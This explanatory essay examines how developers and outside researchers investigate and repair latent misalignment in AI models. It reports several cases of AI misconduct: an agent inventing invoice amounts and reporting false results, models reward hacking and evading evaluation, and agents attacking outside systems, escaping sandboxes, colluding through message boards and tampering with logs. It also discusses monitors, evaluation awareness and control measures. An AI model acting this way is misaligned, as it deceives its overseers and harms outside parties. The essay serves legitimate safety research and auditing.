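Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method that looks more widely for causes. In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events*, she argues that major accidents with similar systemic causes keep happening because people make inadequate changes after each one. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn of "root cause seduction", in which belief in a single root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They usually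 settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, fix the symptom, and leave the process that produced it unchanged.

CAST treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators map everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, from automatic safeguards up to managers and regulators. For each, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. The last question is close to Allspaw's, but CAST investigators ask it about every level of the organisation, not just the engineer nearest the accident.

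In the invoice case, investigators using CAST would ask who decided that the agent could report a result without attaching the evidence, and how that person would have learned that reports were false. CAST would suit Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 even better, because the people who chose had strong feedback about usability but weak feedback about alignment. The company could improve its feedback about alignment without first settling what the missing exercises did to the model.

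Wong (2021) judged CAST more effective than the usual analyses of hospital accidents but found that lack of time and knowledge hindered its use (*Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, an MIT thesis that Leveson helped to supervise). CAST is also subject to the same bias as any other method. An article published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the theory behind CAST among the ready-made models that shape an investigation without anyone noticing. Investigators looking for weak controls will find some, and they could fill a report with them without learning why the AI model invented a number.

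### Which records would separate the explanations?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework that focuses more closely on the model and divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are training and design choices that stay the same across uses, such as the training data, learning method, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The framework uses this last term only to classify behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

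Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The framework therefore produces several hypotheses about one event. Its most useful feature is that it pairs each hypothesis with the records that could test it. The table applies the framework to the invoices.

| Factor | Hypothesis | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Training rewarded reports that looked complete, even when amounts were invented | Training data, feedback and change logs, plus access to the same version of the model |
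| System: scaffolding | The code dropped the database's error message before the model saw it | Inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffolding |
| Context: task | The user's request seemed to allow estimates | The user's prompt |
| Context: tools | The login had expired and there was no way to report this | The tool's errors, its access requirements and its state at the time |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model took the error to mean that the amounts were blank | Chain of thought, actions and replies |
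| Cognitive: decision | The model knew that the amounts were missing and invented them anyway | The same, with reruns to check the stated reason |

The team that renewed the login had tested only the fourth of these. If the scaffolding had dropped the error message, a quick look at the logs would show it, and the model would have been much less at fault. The last two are harder to tell apart because doing so relies on the chain of thought, which may not give the model's real reasons.

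Without such records, different failures also look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one in which it encountered unexpected braking and another in which it misread a stop sign. A database could easily record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

Companies may delete the records needed to investigate a latent failure before anyone discovers it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that a company can extend if an investigation becomes necessary, and longer storage from the start where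 agents do risky work.

Extending the retention period helps only if somebody notices the failure before the records are deleted. Under a 30-day rule, the records from the day of the false invoice report would have been deleted 40 days before the reviewer looked for them. Such a rule keeps evidence longest for failures the company has already detected. There are good privacy reasons for short retention, so a developer might do better to keep a small random sample for a year than everything for a little longer.

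The framework is weakest on training. Investigators could learn from documents and change logs that a developer used human feedback, but to find out whether that feedback rewarded invented numbers, they would need the training episodes, their scores, and the saved checkpoints.

### Is there a tendency to explain?

It makes sense to establish what a model tends to do, and under which conditions, before searching its training history. *Model Incrimination*, whose title means determining whether malign intent lies behind a worrying action, recommends first reading the chain of thought for hypotheses. Investigators then test these by changing the environment, as Anthropic did when it resampled the Mythos 5 transcript with edited evidence. In the invoice case, they might add a sentence telling the agent to leave unknown amounts blank. If the agent stopped inventing amounts, it had probably misunderstood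 what the user wanted; if it continued, that explanation would be less likely.

Investigators can't look up the true reason a model acted, so *Model Incrimination* calls for independent experiments that support the same explanation. It includes six environments for practicing this. A related post, *Why did my model do that?*, describes practice on models that had cheated, reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests or deliberately underperformed. The models did these things without prompting, and each case had several plausible motives. The aim is to be able to show when a model had no bad intent, as well as when it did.

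Such experiments need many reruns. Suppose the added sentence lowers the rate of invented amounts from 8% to 2%. Investigators would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 runs of each, they would most likely see one or two invented amounts without the sentence and none with it, and could not tell whether the sentence had any effect.

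Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic in the first place. They used a standard decomposition:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence can be defined as variance divided by total error. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes are random.

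Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models made less incoherent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though they add that a model could still pursue a badly chosen goal its developers had trained into it.

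If that is right, some failures have no deep cause. Asking why the agent invented amounts in run 37 and not in run 38 may be like asking why a die came up six. Investigators can still explain why the rate is 8% rather than 0.8%, but a root-cause claim based on a single transcript should make readers suspicious.

Critics think the conclusion of Anthropic's "hot mess" paper goes too far. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether it is true. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* says the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday one. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that the link between incoherence and task length is extremely robust, but agreed that the link with a model's intelligence is complex.

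The complaint about the definition matters most for investigators, as a little algebra shows. Score a run 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not, and let p be the rate of misbehaviour. The average score is p, so the squared bias is p². The variance is p(1 − p), the total error is p, and incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

Any rare misbehaviour counts as incoherent under this formula, however purposeful it is. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which gives an incoherence of 0.79. But the worst of those cases, an attack on a real software project, was hardly a random mistake. A model can start on a plan in only some runs and still follow it consistently once it has started. Hägele and colleagues warn that their method needs tasks with well-defined answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

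### What METR wants investigators to ask

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026). "Propensity" means much the same as "disposition". The Decoder summarises METR's questions, which fall into two groups.

One group concerns what happened:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
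- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people, and did separate agents collude?
- Would it have done something worse in slightly different circumstances?

The other concerns causes:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned repairs reliably deal with the cause?

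An outage postmortem would cover the first of these questions and perhaps the last. The question about slightly different circumstances matters most for a latent failure, because it concerns harm that has not happened, and no timeline can answer it.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar events. For the most thorough investigations, it would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one might establish basic facts first.

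The inquiry that followed at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. According to METR, two of its employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days in total, and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. Redwood says that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and calls this an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions and could not ask how the behaviour arose or what else the agents would have been willing to do. The investigators also had no access to the persistent model and apparently could not run any experiments that removed data.

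So the inquiry could answer much of METR's first group of questions but none of the second group. The inquiry's findings about motive are still valuable, because raw reasoning is better evidence than a company's summary of it. But all the public evidence about causes in training comes from OpenAI.

### Reading the training history

OpenAI searched millions of runs from past training and tests and found agents increasingly probing the systems around them. It measured that increase over part of one training run that contributed to the persistent model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. These cases were presumably still rare, since OpenAI plotted them on an expanded scale.

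In one of the cases that training rewarded, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the interface couldn't set it. The agent changed the time by going outside the tools it was supposed to use. OpenAI thinks the messaging habit began with an official tool that lets agents work together. Agents then sometimes left notes for their own use in shared systems, and others that found them inferred that other agents were present.

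The review shows that the behaviour existed before the July tests, so the hacking test alone cannot have created it. The review also describes a mechanism that could have strengthened the behaviour, but it does not show that the rewards caused the rise.

Conditions may have changed during training. If later tasks were harder or more often broken, an unchanged model would have probed more. Notes also accumulate on a shared server, so later agents may have communicated more seriously because they had more to read.

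Rewarded examples are weaker evidence than they look, too. Let p be the probability that a model probes its surroundings on some task, R₁ its average reward when it does, and R₀ its average reward when it does not. Its expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training changes the log-odds of probing in proportion to the slope of this expression:

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

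The difference between the two averages determines whether training encourages probing. If probing earned a reward 30% of the time and honest work earned it 50% of the time, training would discourage probing, even if investigators could find thousands of rewarded examples. On a task that honest work cannot solve, R₀ is close to zero, so even occasional success would encourage probing. That fits OpenAI's emphasis on broken tasks. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a rare habit grows slowly at first and then faster. The push at p = 1% is about ten times the push at 0.1%.

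OpenAI made this kind of comparison for the goblins, but for probing it published only examples and a rising rate. Even such a comparison could not rule out that training that rewarded persistence in general might have increased probing on tasks where probing never earned a reward, because all of a model's habits share the same weights.

In a result closer to an experiment, OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning in the hacking test and found that those allowed to work longer could be more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the amounts, a hidden difference between the tasks is a less likely explanation. The result does not show why longer work might have this effect. It may weaken a model's restraint, or simply give the model more time to find the board.

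This kind of search also depends on accurate records. Agents tried to interfere with their logs, but OpenAI observed no case in which this changed what graders or monitors finally saw, and the agents described these attempts openly in their reasoning. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. The principle from Lundberg and colleagues also applies, since OpenAI admits that hindsight improved its search for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack.

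### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints can remove some of these doubts. If staff run every checkpoint on the same tasks, with a freshly built server each time, neither harder tasks nor old notes can explain a rise in the behaviour. If the behaviour persists once it appears, staff can find where it started by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the history that doesn't contain the start, and repeating. Six tests are enough for 64 checkpoints. A gradual change has no single starting point, so staff can only plot how the behaviour's frequency changes across checkpoints.

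Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who see only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Likewise, investigators who have only the final checkpoint after an incident can show that a disposition exists but not when the model acquired it.

Very rare behaviour is a harder problem. If a model does something once in a million runs, investigators need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* describes a shortcut developed by Goodfire, an interpretability company. A model chooses each next piece of text using scores called logits. The method takes the logits from before and after a training update and exaggerates the change:

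amplified = after + α(after − before)

Suppose an update raises the odds of a dangerous next word from one in a million to one in 100,000 and changes nothing else. With α = 3, the method applies the same tenfold increase three more times, which raises the odds to about one in 100, so investigators would soon see the word.

Investigators would then have to check whether the real model ever produces the behaviour, because the amplified model is an artificial one that nobody uses. The method also finds only what the update changed. If both checkpoints already had the disposition, there is little difference to amplify. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a similar technique, along with one that isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) moved the model's weights. The paper reports that the changes in behaviour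 were concentrated in that direction.

### Removing data and training again

Comparing checkpoints narrows down when a behaviour appeared. Researchers can use data ablation to find out which data produced it. They remove or alter the suspect data, repeat the training, and see whether the behaviour still appears.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies this to OLMo 2, a family of models whose intermediate checkpoints are public. A harmful behaviour emerged by itself during a stage of training in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. Goodfire ranked the pairs by how likely they were to have caused the behaviour. It then deleted the top 30,000 or switched which answer was marked as preferred, and repeated the stage from the checkpoint before it. A baseline model went through the same stage with the data unchanged. Most earlier tests of such methods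 used data that researchers had deliberately poisoned, which is probably an easier problem.

Retraining a model with selected data removed gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers make the change themselves. But some of the measured difference may be due to chance. Goodfire counted harmful answers to only 120 test prompts, and if the true rate were 10% and the answers were independent, two identical models could easily differ by seven percentage points. Repeated training runs also differ by chance, so a single retrained model may mislead. A further comparison, with 30,000 randomly chosen pairs removed, helps to show that the choice of data mattered and not just the amount.

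Multiple causes are a bigger obstacle. If either of two sets of data is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one at a time won't stop it, and investigators may wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. If the behaviour needs both, removing either will stop it, and whichever they remove first will look like the root cause. OpenAI suspected something like the second case behind GPT-4o's sycophancy.

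Investigators can get around this by testing combinations of possible causes. For the message board, OpenAI could train four small models: one with the official collaboration tool, one with access to notes left by other agents, one with both, and one with neither. If only the model with both started leaving messages on an unfamiliar server, neither factor alone would be the cause. Small models might not behave like the persistent one, but repeating a frontier model's full training four times would be extremely expensive. Anthropic used a cheaper method when it restarted Mythos 5's training from a midway checkpoint with more exercises in accepting defeat. However, this tested a remedy, which can work without reversing whatever caused the behavior.

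### Testing the investigators

Any of these methods could fail without anyone knowing, because investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a behaviour in a model themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not confess to the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers varied how they planted the behaviours and how they trained the models not to confess, since a method that works on one kind of training may fail on another.

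With models like these, a developer can measure how often a method finds what is there. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can give a precise figure for how often its searches of training records do so.

The benchmark tests whether auditors can find a behaviour, but not whether they can trace it to its cause. Researchers could add that test, because they know which training produced each behaviour and could ask auditors to pick it out from the rest. Planted behaviours may still be easier to find than those that arise by accident, as the recklessness in Mythos 5 did. Auditors also know that there is something to find. Researchers would have to include models with nothing planted in them to measure how often a method produces a convincing cause for a behaviour that isn't there.

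## How can anyone tell that a latent failure has been fixed?

Investigators who find the right cause still have to show that a repair removed it. This is fairly easy after an outage, because the service comes back and the team can close the review once it finishes its action items. Neither is enough to close a case about a model's disposition, because the service never stopped and the team can complete an action item such as "retrain the model" while the model behaves as it did before.

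Anthropic's checks on its training environments (each a task with its tools and grader) show how a finished action item can mislead. In spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic reports that in April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after staff had fixed them. An outage team would mark that action item complete, but Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

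### Four repairs and the evidence each needs

A developer can block the route by which the harm happened, add a monitor, withdraw the model, or retrain it. Only retraining is meant to change the model's disposition.

| Repair | What it changes | Evidence that it works | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the route | What the model can reach | Capable models and people try to get through and fail | The disposition, and routes nobody tried |
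| Adding a monitor | How soon people find out | It catches cases its builders had not seen, with few enough false alarms that staff still act on them | The disposition, and whatever the monitor misses |
| Retraining the model | The disposition itself | The old model fails a fresh set of situations and the new one passes | Conditions nobody tested |
| Withdrawing the model | Whether anyone uses it | A full list of its copies, the models derived from it and the data it produced | Anything other models learned from it |

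Engineers can check a block by trying to get past it or by having a model try. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its less restricted models to first let the model look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. A pass applies only to that model and setup, so staff have to repeat the check for a stronger model. They also have to look for flaws other than the one they know about, since OpenAI's agents got back on the internet by another route a day after testing resumed.

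A monitor's alerts can become harder to interpret over time if they reduce the model's reward in training. They may become rarer because the model misbehaves less or because it has learned to hide misbehaviour, which can happen when graders see its reasoning. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging evasion. A developer could also keep a separate monitor that has no influence on training and check whether the two still agree.

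In February 2026, Anthropic caught a problem early and fixed it by retraining. Partway through its training, Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling caveats into its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint without these habits. They could roll back the disposition itself because the habits were only days old and easy to see in the text. The finished model still took worrying actions to get around obstacles, so the repair did not remove every tendency of this kind.

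### Anthropic's replication of its own incident

Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises to test whether its newer models would repeat what Mythos 5 had done. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did anything such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

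Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than the earlier Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%), and Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models precisely. The results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to take harmful actions and that its successors are closer to normal, but they don't establish that the failure has been fixed.

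The models' beliefs about their environment also make these rates hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model calls its environment simulated, and a the share of those in which it goes on to do severe harm. If it never does so otherwise, the harmful rate in the test is

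s × a

On a real network, the harmful rate depends on f instead of s, where f is the share of runs in which the model wrongly calls a real system simulated. Suppose s is 60% and a is 55%, so the harmful rate in the test is 33%. If a stays the same on a real network and f is only 1%, the harmful rate is about 0.6%. If f is 60%, the rate is 33% again. The replication doesn't measure f. For Mythos 5, f may be high, because that model called the real internet a simulation throughout most of its attack.

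Researchers would also have to measure f while the model is struggling with a task, because fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence from the incident as real when they had nothing to gain from calling it fake.

Anthropic's replays of the original transcripts come closer to testing this, since the evidence in them came from real systems. Anthropic put each model at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and sampled one more turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back and did worse than the research model itself. A single turn that follows another model's actions is also weak evidence of how a model would behave from the start.

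According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. Only better training would count as a repair, and a falling rate of misbehaviour in simulations is compatible with either explanation.

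### A model can pass one replication and fail another

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated company. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on environments open to reward hacking, and that version attacked the company in 38% of runs.

The altered model served as a positive control, a case that the test should detect. Without it, eight scores of zero might only have meant that the simulation was too hard or too obviously fake for any model to attack. A developer that wants to declare a failure fixed needs such a control, and the model from the original incident is the obvious candidate.

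However, Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that scored zero. A developer that knew only about OpenAI's incident and tested Mythos 5 against it would have cleared the model, even though it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs on the other replication. The two scenarios involve similar conduct, but a model's behaviour can depend on details that investigators have no reason to think important.

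### Testing monitors on past incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5, a released model, for hacking would have blocked all three, and the automatic safety check in Claude Code would have blocked two. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three.

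The hacking classifiers and the Claude Code check could have stopped the same conduct in an ordinary product. But Anthropic does not use them in its cybersecurity tests, where the incidents took place, because they would flag too much of the work those tests require.

OpenAI similarly calculates that its current monitoring would have paged staff about the Hugging Face attack more than a day before the breach, and reports that production settings could cut the behaviour more than a hundredfold.

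Both claims concern the incident that prompted the repairs. Engineers who improve a monitor after an attack know which transcripts contain it, what the agents did and when an alert would have been useful. They can adjust the monitor until it catches that attack, even if it gets no better at catching others. Anthropic's hacking classifiers were not made for this failure, so their success is better evidence than that of its new blocking monitors.

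Even a monitor that its builders never tuned on the incidents needs many of them to prove itself. If it catches each incident independently with probability r, it catches all n with probability rⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest detection rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

With one incident, r is only 5%. It rises to 37% with three and 74% with ten, and a developer would need 59 to support a claim of 95%. No company has disclosed 59 serious incidents, so developers have to stage most of their test cases. People who did not build the monitor should write these cases, and the developer should hold some back until the monitor is finished. The developer should also run the monitor with the same settings over an ordinary month and count the false alarms, because a monitor that pages staff constantly would also have paged them before the breach.

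OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour came from changing the models' surroundings, so it isn't evidence that anyone has repaired the disposition. The ratio also doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains. If one run in ten was harmful before, a hundredfold cut still leaves 1,000 harmful runs in every million.

### How a trait can outlive its repair

A developer may repair or withdraw one model and then find the same trait in the next. By the time OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a training reward, it was already training a successor that had the habit too.

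This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. If a million of the old model's transcripts go into the new model's training data and 0.1% of them show the trait, a filter that finds 90% of those 1,000 transcripts still leaves 100. Staff can search for a word like "goblin", but no keyword identifies recklessness, and a reckless transcript can look like determined and successful work.

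Choosing only successful transcripts could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent is reckless in 1% of its attempts at a set of hard tasks, and its reckless attempts succeed 60% of the time while its careful ones succeed 20% of the time. If staff keep only the successes, the reckless share of the data rises from 1% to about 3%, even though nobody was selecting for recklessness.

Reused training environments carry a different risk, because they can produce the trait anew. Anthropic's altered Opus 4.8 learned to attack from 80 reward-hackable environments, all taken from the company's real stock. Cleaning the old model's transcripts would not repair such environments, or vice versa, so a developer has to trace both before it can say that withdrawing a model ended the problem.

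A trait may also return after it appears to be fixed. Anthropic ran each of 12 simulated scenarios five times and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 1 for Mythos Preview, 4 for Mythos 5 and 1 again for Mythos 5.1. If staff had closed the case after testing Mythos Preview, they would have had to reopen it for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had not been tracking this trait closely before the incidents, so the low scores of its newest models are a by-product of other changes to training. It has some evidence that additional alignment exercises helped. But as long as the main cause of the problem in Mythos 5 is unknown, a later change could accidentally undo the improvement, and this might not show up in counts of biased reasoning from training records. Mythos 5.1 showed mild biased reasoning in about 2.5% of its training episodes, slightly more than Mythos 5 did late in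 training, yet it did much better on the simulated scenarios.

The developer should therefore close a case about a disposition only for a named model with stated tools and safeguards, and only with an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour. For example, 150 clean runs of a replication that Mythos 5 failed 82% of the time would support an upper bound of about 2% in that replication. The tests should include situations that weren't used to design the repair. The developer should reopen the case when it trains a successor, gives the model new tools or removes a safeguard the closure relied on.

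### What a quiet record is worth

Many developers will be tempted to use a simpler standard and treat a failure as fixed if nothing bad has happened since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of experience. One of its supporting claims is that the company's history with earlier models makes it unlikely that current models have severe and pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed.

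METR published an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

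The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples the company had withheld from the public version.

If limited capability keeps the risk low, a record without catastrophes is poor evidence of good dispositions. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous disposition. If such a model would have had a 90% chance of causing visible harm by now, seeing no visible harm lowers their estimate to about 1%. If the chance was only 5% because the model isn't capable enough, their estimate falls only to 9.5%. Weak monitoring has the same effect, since harm can go undetected.

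The record is even less relevant to a more capable model. A disposition that was harmless because the old model lacked the skill to act on it may be dangerous in the new one. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the report's limitations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, says the reviewers would have been less confident if the model had not already been deployed for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had broken into an outsider's system during a test, but Anthropic did not find the transcript until August. When METR wrote the review, Anthropic had also not yet disclosed that graders had seen the model's reasoning in a large share of some training. Neither failure happened in deployment, so the deployment record was accurate but could not have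 revealed either one.

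## Can a blameless company investigate itself?

Most of the evidence about whether Anthropic and OpenAI have repaired their models comes from the companies themselves. Each company designed its own tests, ran them and chose what to publish.

A blameless review protects engineers from punishment for their mistakes, but it doesn't resolve whether their employer should investigate itself. An airline can protect pilots who report their errors and still have to accept outside investigators after a crash.

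### Blamelessness matters more when nothing has broken

An engineer who causes an outage gains little by keeping quiet, because colleagues can usually trace it to the faulty release through the logs anyway. But if an engineer accidentally sends a model's reasoning to a grader, the service keeps running, and perhaps nobody else looks at that code for a year. The company may find out only if that engineer speaks up or a colleague happens to notice.

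Suppose that k people know about a fault and that each reports it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the company hears about it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a promise not to punish anyone raises the chance that each person who knows about a problem will report it from 50% to 80%. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 97% to almost 100%. If only one person knows, it rises from 50% to 80%. The promise therefore helps most when very few people know. Colleagues tend to share the same fears, so all five are more likely to stay silent than this calculation suggests, which strengthens the case for the promise.

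The objection to blameless reviews is that they can hide decisions made by senior people. A review that avoids naming anyone can describe a choice as if it were an event, as in "the test continued" or "the release went ahead." Readers then don't learn who weighed the risk, what they knew or what they hoped to gain. That matters little when an engineer has mistyped a setting, but if a leader accepted a known risk to meet a launch date, the review has left out a main cause.

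But investigators can examine decisions without punishing anyone. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigation board promised witnesses confidentiality and still published a detailed account of managers' decisions. Foam had struck the wing at launch, and engineers had tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers had not obtained them. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. The board concluded that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

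Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in its account of how it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It explained the choice and admitted the mistake without naming anyone, and other developers can still learn from the account.

A company can keep its promise not to blame staff and still explain its decisions. It is harder to find someone who will press its leaders for their reasons, because employees who depend on those leaders for their jobs are badly placed to do it.

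### A latent failure puts no pressure on the company

Customer complaints and continuing losses push a company to find the cause of an outage, but they don't push it to look for a bad disposition that nobody has noticed in a model. While the disposition goes unnoticed, customers are content and the company loses money only if it investigates.

Suppose that finding a fault would delay a release at a cost of $200 million. Leaving the fault in place carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. The company's own expected loss from the accident is $100 million, so it expects to save money by not finding the fault. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $500 million, so the search is well worth making. Legal liability could change the company's decision by making it pay more of the total loss.

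Finding a safety problem can slow a company's work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. Finding a problem can also create a legal duty, since companies generally have to report an incident once they know about it. METR concedes that disclosure rules may encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. One option METR proposes is to share the information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

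These incentives can affect an investigation even if nobody hides anything. A company can give the search a small budget or stop at the first plausible explanation. In its July diagnosis, Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the model, which was convenient for the company. Anthropic says it was overconfident because it wanted to disclose quickly, and nothing published suggests bad faith.

Some evidence also favours the companies. Anthropic overturned its own diagnosis six weeks later, in a way that made its models look worse. OpenAI searched old training runs for accidental chain-of-thought grading, even though no customer could have noticed it. Companies sometimes investigate themselves well, but outsiders can't tell how often they choose not to investigate.

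### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse some 1,300 transcripts.

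OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, to run from when a model first gained administrator access to the package server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates leave out May, when agents first used a message board and reached the internet, and 19 July, when agents read secrets from OpenAI's own systems.

The alert of 27 June falls within the period, but the two sides had agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, investigation process and planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not ask whether the on-call staff should have stopped the test. This left OpenAI to examine the questions on which it had most reason to be lenient with itself. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and could not check its claims.

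OpenAI also selected the evidence. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps. To check that set for completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the main message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a bit over 90% of what agents did there. This is a good check for any outside inquiry, because comparing two sets of records reveals events that are missing from one of them. It would fail only if somebody had removed the same events from both.

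The three investigators could not have read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to say explicitly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

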